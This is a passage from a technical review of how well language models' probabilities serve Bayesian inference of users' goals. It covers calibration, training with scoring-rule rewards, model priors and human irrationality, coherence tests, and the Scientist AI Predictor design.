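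The choice of data to collect isn't obvious either. Purchase records are convenient, but people sometimes buy the wrong thing. If the researcher treats every purchase as the person's true goal, the data won't show those mistakes, even though the likelihood should account for them.

In some laboratory tasks the goal is known. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests whether a model that must pick and place a piece can tell which one its partner means. The experiment compares the token probability of the chosen piece with the confidence the model states for every available piece when asked separately. The stated confidences were better calibrated than the raw token probabilities and better separated right choices from wrong ones. Only the stated confidences could be used for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, because their token probabilities were unavailable.

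That test also covers every candidate goal, whereas calibration studies commonly check only the answer the model rates most probable. A Bayesian assistant needs calibrated probabilities for the other goals too, because the person's next remark may support one that currently ranks third.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found the same for the pretrained GPT-4, but found that its calibration was worse after post-training for chat.

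*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains why this might happen. Pretraining minimises log loss on text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some class of questions but right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of its most likely answer whenever it is 70% confident. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement if the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. The claim that pretraining finds these improvements is a conjecture, with partial proofs and a good deal of experimental support.

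The experiments covered Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Among the pretrained models that answered without reasoning, small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B isolates the effect of the training objective. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were both trained with a log score, which is a proper scoring rule, and both were fairly well calibrated. The third version had further training by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the replies that raters preferred, and was significantly miscalibrated. So the miscalibration seems to come from objectives that are not proper scoring rules, not from post-training as such.

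The argument also fails when a model reasons before answering, because the model often can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. On school mathematics, pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most frequent answer was nearly always right, but it appeared in far fewer than 100% of samples.

This theory predicts calibration on data like the training text, but not about what an assistant's users want, which limits its use for goal inference.

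In post-trained models, which most people use, neither token probabilities nor stated confidence consistently does better. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The table shows four of the methods. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | ECE, instruction-tuned models | AUROC | ECE, reasoning models | AUROC |
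|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is true | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Attention Score | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence was the worst calibrated here, with an average gap of 59 to 71 points. Like version B in the earlier example, Attention Score has an excellent ECE but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The token probability ranks answers well, so an assistant would do better with it if the assistant's designer could correct the scale.

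The placement task gave the opposite order, with stated confidence ahead of raw token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence also did better for chat models from 2023. In the paper's own experiment on a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the two methods had nearly the same ECE (0.36 for the answer's token probability, 0.37 for stated confidence), but the AUROC was 0.72 for token probability and only 0.50, no better than chance, for stated confidence. Because the results are mixed, a designer has to measure both methods on the task at hand.

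### Training for honest probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The correctness term removes this incentive. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the best confidence is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly.

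The log score is proper, but it does not work in the same place. With honest confidence, an answer that has an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a log penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn more, at 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the scheme works with proper scoring rules whose penalties are bounded.

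They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an ECE of 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty reduced it to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% without the penalty). Part of the improvement came from having the model write out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the penalty mattered more. Adding only the analysis reduced the ECE to 0.34, while adding only the penalty reduced it to 0.09.

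On six other question sets, the ECE was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the penalty. This is a large improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on average is still a poor source of priors. Goal inference would presumably differ even more from the training questions than these sets do. One could apply the same reward to goals by defining *c* as whether the person turned out to want what the model predicted. The model would then learn the frequencies of goals in whichever population supplied the training data.

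### How model priors compare with real preferences

A prior over goals can fail before anyone assigns probabilities, because the model must first generate the candidate goals. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) asked models to propose hypotheses in 20 Questions and film recommendation. The samples concentrated on a few possibilities, even with careful prompting and a high temperature, so their system gives the surviving hypotheses equal weights. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats this lack of variety as a form of miscalibration, like the confident invention of facts. In both cases, the model puts too much probability on too few answers.

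The airport experiment by Huang and colleagues showed that asking for a whole distribution helps with the crowding. When they repeated such requests with nine open models, each model was fairly consistent with itself, and its most probable choices settled after a few replies. But the models disagreed with one another. Two sizes of Llama named the same five most probable destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. Over 20 replies about a traveller from Indianapolis, the 70-billion-parameter Llama named 32 destinations, the 405-billion version 54 and the 8-billion version 100. Changing the size of the model changed the distribution more than changing the prompt did. Huang and colleagues did not compare the distributions with real travel, but two priors that differ this much can't both match the same travellers. A model's consistency with itself is also not evidence that its prior is accurate.

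A prior may also lean towards certain kinds of outcome. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism by giving 16 models 60 short scenarios and asking, in separate questions, for the probability of success and the probability of failure. Their measure is

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-),$$

where *s*<sup>+</sup> is the percentage for success and *s*<sup>−</sup> the percentage for failure. Fourteen models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative Skew, which they call pessimistic.

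I doubt that "optimistic" is the right word, because the formula equals *s*<sup>+</sup> + *s*<sup>−</sup> − 100, which gives the same result if success and failure are swapped.

A positive Skew means that a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, but it does not indicate which outcome the model favours. A model that answers 70 for success and 40 for failure has a Skew of +10, and so does one that answers 40 for success and 70 for failure. Even a model that always put success 20 points too high and failure 20 points too low would have a Skew of 0.

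The finding still matters for priors because most of these models assign too much total probability to a goal and its opposite when asked about each separately. Cho and Koshiyama compared pairs of models before and after chat training. The training lowered the Skew, which measures this excess, in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs, so a correction fitted to one family could make another worse. On 15 further items that stated the base rate, every model reported the stated figure. A designer who knows how common each goal is among the users can therefore put those frequencies in the prompt.

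*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with real preferences. It uses seven datasets of people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Six came from surveys with hypothetical options and one from real trips in London. For each new person, a language model read a description of the task and a short profile, then stated trade-offs in everyday units, such as how many Swiss francs the traveller would pay to save an hour. The program converted these answers into the centre of a prior over the person's preferences, and a standard Bayesian procedure updated that prior after each choice.

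Before any choices were observed, the resulting predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from an uninformed prior. Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good prior. The number was about 6 to 40 by log score, depending on the dataset, and at most about six by accuracy on all datasets but one. On most datasets the prior was almost as good without the personal profile, so the model mainly contributed knowledge of how people in general choose, and rather little about how travellers differ.

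The model was much worse at estimating its own uncertainty. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold to get a usable prior. A range of 29 to 31 francs an hour, for example, would become 14 to 46. Repeating the question did not help, because the spread of the answers came from randomness in text generation rather than uncertainty about the person. They eventually set one width themselves and used it for all seven datasets, so the good log scores are partly due to their choice.

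A simple case shows how much a narrow prior can slow learning. If the prior and the errors in the evidence are both normally distributed, the prior has the weight of σ²/*s*² observations, where *s* is the prior's standard deviation and σ is that of a single observation. Making *s* 16 times too small multiplies this weight by 16², or 256. It would then take 256 observations to match a prior that one observation should have matched.

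### Likelihoods and how people really choose

A likelihood is a claim about how people with a given goal behave, and it can be wrong even if the prior is perfect. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested such claims with gambles. A typical question offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They took 9,831 of these problems, each answered by at least 15 people, from an existing dataset and asked five models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose.

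With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices between gambles had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "choose the gamble with the higher expected value". People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions were informative, with a correlation of 0.61 with the real choices, but they followed the rule much more closely than people do. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to the humans' actual choices.

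Reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The error probably rose partly because the reasoned answers hardly varied between runs, so Liu and colleagues took one answer per problem. This amounts to predicting that either everyone or no one will choose a gamble, while real participants were often divided. The models also leaned towards expected value when asked directly for the share of people who would choose each gamble, so the use of single answers is not the whole explanation. Squared error matters more than correlation for a Bayesian assistant, because Bayes' rule uses the size of each likelihood.

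Liu and colleagues then asked models the reverse question, what a choice reveals about someone's preferences. The models compared 47 choices among sets of sweets or electric shocks and judged which ones showed a stronger preference for a particular item. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for sweets correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by human observers and at 0.95 with that of a rational Bayesian model. People also interpret others' choices as rational. An assistant that shares this assumption will draw conclusions that seem natural to an onlooker but may be wrong about the person who made the choice. The experiment could not test this, because the choices were invented and did not reflect anyone's real preferences.

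The damage is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a traveller wants either a cheap flight or a fast one, and must pick between one of each. A common model of noisy choice gives the probability of picking the flight that suits the goal as

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1},$$

where β measures how reliably people choose what suits them. If β is 1, they pick the suitable flight 73% of the time. If β is 4, they do so 98% of the time. In this model a choice changes the log-odds between the two goals by exactly β.

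Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the traveller wants a cheap flight, but the traveller picks the fast one. Perhaps they misread the price.

| | True β = 1 | Assumed β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the fast flight if they want a cheap one | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Odds in favour of "fast" from this choice | 2.7 to one | 55 to one |
| Probability that they want a cheap flight, afterwards | 0.77 | 0.14 |

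After one odd choice, the assistant should still think that the traveller probably wants a cheap flight, but the assumed β reverses its opinion. If the traveller picks a cheap flight next time, the calculations with the correct and assumed β both return to 0.90, so the danger is that the assistant acts before then. Consistent choices also make the assistant overconfident. Starting from even odds, two cheap flights in a row should give 0.88, but the assistant that assumes a β of 4 arrives at 0.9997 and has little reason to ask anything more. This error grows with each consistent choice, unlike an error in the prior odds, which stays the same size as evidence comes in.

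Later studies suggest that the tendency continued in models released after 2024. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, used a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Fully rational players would all choose 0 when the fraction is below one, but people usually don't. Models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models in simulated business experiments reproduced the direction of human forecasting errors but on average came closer to the optimal decision than people did.

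Greater capability doesn't reliably fix this. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-Nano simulated users better than the larger GPT-4.1, and that extended reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's simulations. The paper suggests that stronger models may produce overly rational answers with too little variety. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared where simulated and real users first click on a page, and found that the main discrepancies remained when reasoning was turned on in GPT-5.2.

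The models' own decisions have also become more rational. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that the newer model chose the higher expected value more consistently in six of seven families. Most older models had calculated the expected value correctly even when they chose against it, so the newer ones differ mainly in acting on the calculation. This makes a model's own choice a poor substitute for a prediction of the user's choice. It doesn't show that the models predict the same behavior from people, since a model could follow expected value itself and still predict that a person won't. Across model families, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

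Even a model that matches people's choices on average may weigh the reasons for them differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products, with a sentence of context that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often as a treat, on average more than twice as often, as research on shoppers would predict. That research also predicts that people buying a treat care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. The study compared the models with a theory of human choice and earlier experiments, not with people who answered the same questions. If a model predicts shoppers' behavior from the same weights that guide its own choices, it could correctly predict that someone will buy the premium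 product and still misjudge what the purchase implies about their goals.

These two kinds of error need different corrections. In the flight example, raising each likelihood to the power 1/4 before applying Bayes' rule would give the right posterior. A designer could estimate the power from the choices of real users whose goals are known. No single power can correct a model that misjudges which features of a product people respond to. Simulated users are a poor way to find either error, because a language model playing the user may make the same mistakes as the assistant about how people choose.

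## Whether probabilities given at one moment fit together

Three rules of probability provide simple tests of whether a model's answers to related questions are coherent:

- The probabilities of a statement and its opposite sum to one.
- A conjunction, such as "wants tea and wants milk", is no more probable than either of its parts.
- By the law of total probability, a statement's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible case *z*, weighted by how probable each case is:

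$$P(X) = \sum_z P(X \mid z)\,P(z)$$

Suppose a café customer will order either tea or coffee, and X is the statement that the customer wants milk. A model gives tea a probability of 0.7. It puts the probability of milk at 0.9 if the customer wants tea and 0.2 if they want coffee. These answers imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 for milk. But when someone asks the model directly whether the customer wants milk, it answers 0.80. The residual is the gap between the two in log-odds:

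$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \log\frac{0.69}{0.31} = 1.39 - 0.80 = 0.59$$

A residual of 0.59 corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in the odds. Asking the direct question therefore shifts the model's odds as much as a remark that customers who want milk are 1.8 times as likely to make as customers who don't, even though the customer has said nothing.

### The betting argument

The best-known argument for coherence is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument has four premises:

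1. If a person's probability for X is *p*, they consider *p* dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, and they will buy or sell at that price. The fair price of a ticket with a refund if some condition fails is their probability for X given the condition.
2. A person who considers each of several bets fair also considers the whole package fair.
3. If a person's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can assemble a package of bets, each at a price the person considers fair, that is certain to lose them money.
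4. Probabilities that commit a person to a certain loss are irrational.

The third premise is a theorem. Its converse also holds, so no such package exists against someone whose probabilities are coherent. In the café example, the bookmaker needs four bets. The table shows how many dollars the model would gain or lose on each.

| Bet | Tea, milk | Tea, no milk | Coffee, milk | Coffee, no milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
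| Buys a ticket on milk for 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Sells a ticket on milk for 0.90, with a refund if the order is coffee | −0.10 | +0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells a ticket on milk for 0.20, with a refund if the order is tea | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Sells 0.7 of a ticket on tea for 0.49 | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Total | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The model loses 11 cents in every case, which is exactly the difference between 0.80 and 0.69.

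The obvious objection to the first premise is that people can refuse to bet, and a language model has no money to lose. Defenders usually reply that the bets only expose an existing fault. The last three bets together amount to selling a ticket on milk for 0.69, so the model's probabilities imply two prices for the same ticket. This is a good reply, but it makes the bets unnecessary to the argument. A hypothetical bet won't persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong with having two prices.

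A more technical objection to the second premise is that it assumes the values of separate bets add up, which is close to what the argument is supposed to prove about probabilities. An objection to the fourth is that incoherence exposes a person to guaranteed gains as well as guaranteed losses. The same prices would earn the model a guaranteed 11 cents if the bookmaker took the other side of every bet. Coherence is also too strict a standard for any real reasoner. A mathematician who gives an unproved theorem a probability of 0.9 is incoherent, because a logical truth must have a probability of one, but this is hardly irrational.

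Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy rather than money. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a proof by Leitgeb and Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a more accurate coherent set. If a model gives milk a probability of 0.70 and no milk 0.40, changing these to 0.65 and 0.35 slightly lowers the sum of squared errors in either case, from 0.250 to 0.245 if the customer wants milk and from 0.850 to 0.845 if not.

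Incoherence can also change what an assistant does. Suppose it adds milk without asking whenever the model's probability that the customer wants milk is at least 0.75. It will add the milk if its program queries the model about milk directly, but will check with the customer if the program queries the model about the drink first. An incoherent model gives different probabilities for the same goal depending on how the question is split up, and a programmer usually chooses the split for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer.

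### Early tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half concerned politics and technology. The models judged each event separately, along with combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, for instance

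$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

The results were often not zero, and the errors followed a pattern already known from experiments with people. Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms tended to come out near zero. Those with one more added term than subtracted terms came out too high, and those with two more came out higher still. The larger model in each family was more coherent, but no model was fully coherent.

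One explanation is that each answer shrinks towards one half. In the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a person who wants to judge an event of probability θ imagines *N* cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior centred on one half. If β is the strength of that prior, the average judgment is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

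With *N* = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. If A has probability 0.3, "B and not A" 0.2 and "A or B" 0.5, the judgments are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The expression above then equals 0.10 instead of zero, because the constant 0.1 is added twice and subtracted only once. In a rival theory, the same pattern comes from random noise in the judgments, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two theories.

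If language models do shrink their answers like this, their probabilities for a list of goals could sum to much more than 1. Suppose a program asks separately about ten goals that exclude each other and cover every possibility, and each judgment is 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1. The true probabilities sum to 1, but the judgments sum to 0.8 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.8. A goal with a true probability of 0.50 gets a judgment of 0.50, and rescaling the list to sum to 1 reduces it to 0.28. Checking that the judgments for an event and its opposite sum to 1 would not reveal the problem, because an event with probability 0.3 gets 0.34 and its opposite gets 0.66.

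Some other cause must therefore explain why most models in Cho and Koshiyama's 2026 study gave success and failure probabilities that added up to more than 100%. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its excess over 100% fell by only about a third. Newer models do better on conjunctions. On 50 items, the five models with full results, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts at most 10% of the time.

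A failed test does not always mean that the model's beliefs are inconsistent. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that a model may have an ability but fail to show it because of how a question is phrased. Zhu and Griffiths repeated identical prompts and found that the answers varied most for events with probabilities near 50%, but they did not test different wordings.

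### Seven frontier models and a hidden cause

The most informative test of current models is from October 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models obey the law of total probability when they have to infer *z* from evidence. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives the accuracy of each kind, the share of sources that are careful, and each source's record. The model is asked, in separate conversations, for

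- the probability that the plant will close (correct answer 0.307),
- the probability that a particular newspaper is careful (0.258) or careless (0.742),
- the probability that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful (0.114) or careless (0.374).

The correct answers fit together, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash computed the residual from the model's own answers as in the café example, after raising any answer below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering any above 0.99 to 0.99.

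Other items were about faults in a machine, given an inspection log, or about claims with several linked parts, given reports of varying reliability. Potash took the claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, and replaced the names with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. Most kinds of item came in two versions, one that stated every probability and one that used only words such as "usually". The correct answers and the probabilities of the hidden cause were all between 0.1 and 0.9, because even a poor model would look coherent near 0 or 1.

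To separate incoherence from sensitivity to wording, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, for instance "How likely is it that" instead of "What is the probability that". Suppose the three residuals for an item are +0.4, −0.4 and 0. The model is unstable, but averaging its answers over wordings would remove most of the problem. If they are +0.4 each time, averaging achieves nothing. Even a perfectly coherent model's average over three wordings will miss zero by chance, so Potash subtracted the expected effect of this noise:

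$$(\text{persistent residual})^2 = \text{mean of } \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for item *i* over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. The table gives the results in log-odds, with 95% intervals for the persistent residual.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
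| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.50 |

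The mean residual averages absolute values over 90 items. The persistent residual covers a smaller set and is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the mean residual.

On the probability scale, the direct answer and the answer assembled from parts differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference between the two best models is not statistically significant. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from wording, while much of Gemini's persists. DeepSeek's two answers nearly matched on most items (the median gap was 0.3 points) but were far apart on a few.

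A fixed correction would not help much, because the persistent residuals differ from item to item and the overall bias differs between models. Overall, Haiku's direct answers tended to be slightly higher than the answers calculated from its component probabilities, and Gemini's tended to be slightly lower.

The models had little trouble with short calculations. On the source and machine-fault items that stated every probability, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. The linked claims were harder even with all the numbers given, with residuals from 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.38 for Haiku. Replacing the numbers with words raised these to 0.16 and 0.80. Words alone caused less difficulty, since six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on the verbal machine-fault items. The residuals were largest when a model had to both interpret verbal evidence and combine several uncertain claims,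 which is roughly what an assistant does when a person's remarks bear on several parts of a goal.

Longer reasoning did not make the probabilities more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When rewording a question led the same model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

Within each model, items with larger residuals also had less accurate direct answers, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability are 0.6 apart in log-odds, at least one must be off by 0.3 or more. A large residual is therefore a useful warning sign in goal inference, where nobody knows the right answer when the assistant has to act. A small residual is less informative, since answers with residuals of at most 0.1 still had average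 errors of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near even odds. On the verbal items, some of this error comes from translating a word like "usually" into a different number from the one the item's designer had in mind.

The models mostly passed Potash's simpler checks. The probabilities that each model gave to the possible hidden causes typically summed to within 0.02 of one. These totals look better than those Cho and Koshiyama found for success and failure, but Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios gave no frequencies or records to calculate from, and most of their models were older.

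The comparison covers a small sample of 95 items, five of which test a different rule about interventions, and the persistent residuals come from only 57. Three models also ran at a different reasoning setting from the rest. None of the items concerns a user's goals. A hidden cause plays the same part in the calculation as a goal, but an inspection log is tidier evidence than a conversation.

### Goal first or answer first

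The same problem arises when an assistant considers what a person might say next. To plan a question, it needs a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of goal and answer. It can get one from a language model in two ways. It can ask for the probability of each goal, then the probability of each answer given that goal. Or it can ask for the probability of each answer, then the probability of each goal given that answer. Choudhury and colleagues call the first the prior–likelihood pairing and the second the data–estimation pairing.

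Suppose the possible goals are cocoa and noodles, and the assistant might ask "sweet or savoury?" When the goal comes first, the model gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It then gives the answer "sweet" a probability of 0.9 if the person wants cocoa and 0.2 if they want noodles. When the answer comes first, the model gives "sweet" a probability of 0.7. It then gives cocoa a probability of 0.9 if the answer is "sweet" and 0.1 if it is "savoury".

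| Combination | Goal first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa, "sweet" | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Noodles, "sweet" | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Cocoa, "savoury" | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| Noodles, "savoury" | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Total for cocoa | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Each column is a valid probability distribution, but the two differ. Before the person has answered, cocoa has a probability of 0.50 in one and 0.66 in the other. The model's probabilities do not define a single joint distribution over goals and answers, so the distribution the assistant uses depends on which construction the programmer chooses.

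No choice of prior can make the two columns agree. In the goal-first column, the odds of cocoa are 4.5 to one after "sweet" and one to eight after "savoury", a ratio of 36. Changing the prior multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 36. In the answer-first column, the odds are nine to one and one to nine, a ratio of 81. The two columns therefore differ in how strongly the answer counts as evidence about the goal.

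Choudhury and colleagues recommend starting with the goal in most cases, then predicting the answer given that goal. Their method of choosing questions needs only samples from the first step but a full set of probabilities from the second. A multiple-choice question has few possible answers, so the model can give each one a probability. The possible goals may be whole paragraphs about someone's taste in films, and a model's probabilities over paragraphs measure its uncertainty poorly. Starting with the answer could work better if the goals were few and the answers long and complicated.

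Going goal first also lets the designer replace the model's prior, for example with the frequencies of goals among real users, and it keeps the current belief about the goal independent of the next question. If the assistant goes answer first, it calculates the probability of cocoa by averaging over imagined answers, so the result might be 0.66 when it considers a question about taste and 0.55 when it considers one about price, before it has asked either. Choudhury and colleagues' own experiments with the game 20 Questions also favoured going goal first. Fixing one construction gives the assistant a coherent set of numbers, but the model still gives conflicting answers to the other set of questions, and either set could be more accurate.

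### Training for consistency

Researchers have also proposed training models so that different routes to a probability agree. *Position* (2026) describes a general way to do this, which is to add a penalty for inconsistency to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the data} + \lambda \times \text{inconsistency}$$

The inconsistency could be the average squared residual, for instance, with λ setting how much it counts. The loss on the data is essential. A model that was certain that every customer wanted black coffee would have no residuals at all. (*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a similar penalty to a model's successive beliefs over time.)

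The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, a design from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of the design's central component, the Predictor, which gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language and pursues no goals of its own. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability each statement would have after conditioning a broad prior on the entire training dataset.

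The dataset separates what people say from what is true. "The customer said they want tea" would be an observed fact, while "the customer wants tea" would be a hidden statement that helps explain the remark. Bengio and colleagues list people's intentions among the things that cannot be observed directly in any dataset, so a user's goals would always have to be inferred.

The Predictor can answer a query directly, which is fast but, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, potentially incoherent. Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that bear on the query. The Predictor then estimates how probable those statements are and what would follow from them, and averages the results. If it gave the café customer a direct probability of 0.80 for milk but its estimates about tea and coffee implied only 0.69, the training objective should penalise the gap.

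Formally, the objective *J* assigns a non-negative loss to every possible Predictor *Q* and satisfies

$$J(Q) = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad Q = P_n,$$

where $P_n$ is the posterior given the *n* records in the dataset. Since $P_n$ is a single probability distribution, a Predictor that matched it exactly would obey every rule of probability. Matching it is a much stronger requirement than coherence, because many coherent distributions do not fit the data.

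This is only a specification, and Bengio and colleagues do not supply a concrete objective that meets it or a finished method for preparing the data. They prove that unwarranted confidence becomes rare as training continues, but the proof assumes the hard part, that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will face. They also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the limit depends on two quantities that they say nobody can directly compute in practice. They report no trained Predictor and leave empirical validation to future work. They suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on the new objective as one experiment, but expect that even then no real Predictor would be perfectly consistent.

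Potash's results show why the effect of an inconsistency penalty depends so much on the data used with it. The penalty falls whenever two answers move closer together, whichever was right. Where Gemini's residual was above 0.5, the answer assembled from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, so moving the direct answer towards it would usually help. For Haiku the figure was 28%, so the same change would usually make the direct answer worse. DeepSeek's largest errors were in the probabilities of the hidden causes, which correspond to an assistant's belief about the goal. Correcting such errors through training would require records of what people actually wanted.

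## How far models move when evidence accumulates

People seldom reveal a goal in a single remark, so an assistant has to combine several. A model whose probabilities fit together at any one moment can still move by the wrong amount when the next remark arrives. The update slope measures the size of the move:

$$\text{update slope} = \frac{\text{observed change in log-odds}}{\text{change in log-odds that Bayes' rule demands}}$$

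A slope of 1 means that the model updated by exactly the right amount. A slope between 0 and 1 means under-updating, a slope above 1 means over-updating, and a negative slope means that the model moved in the wrong direction.

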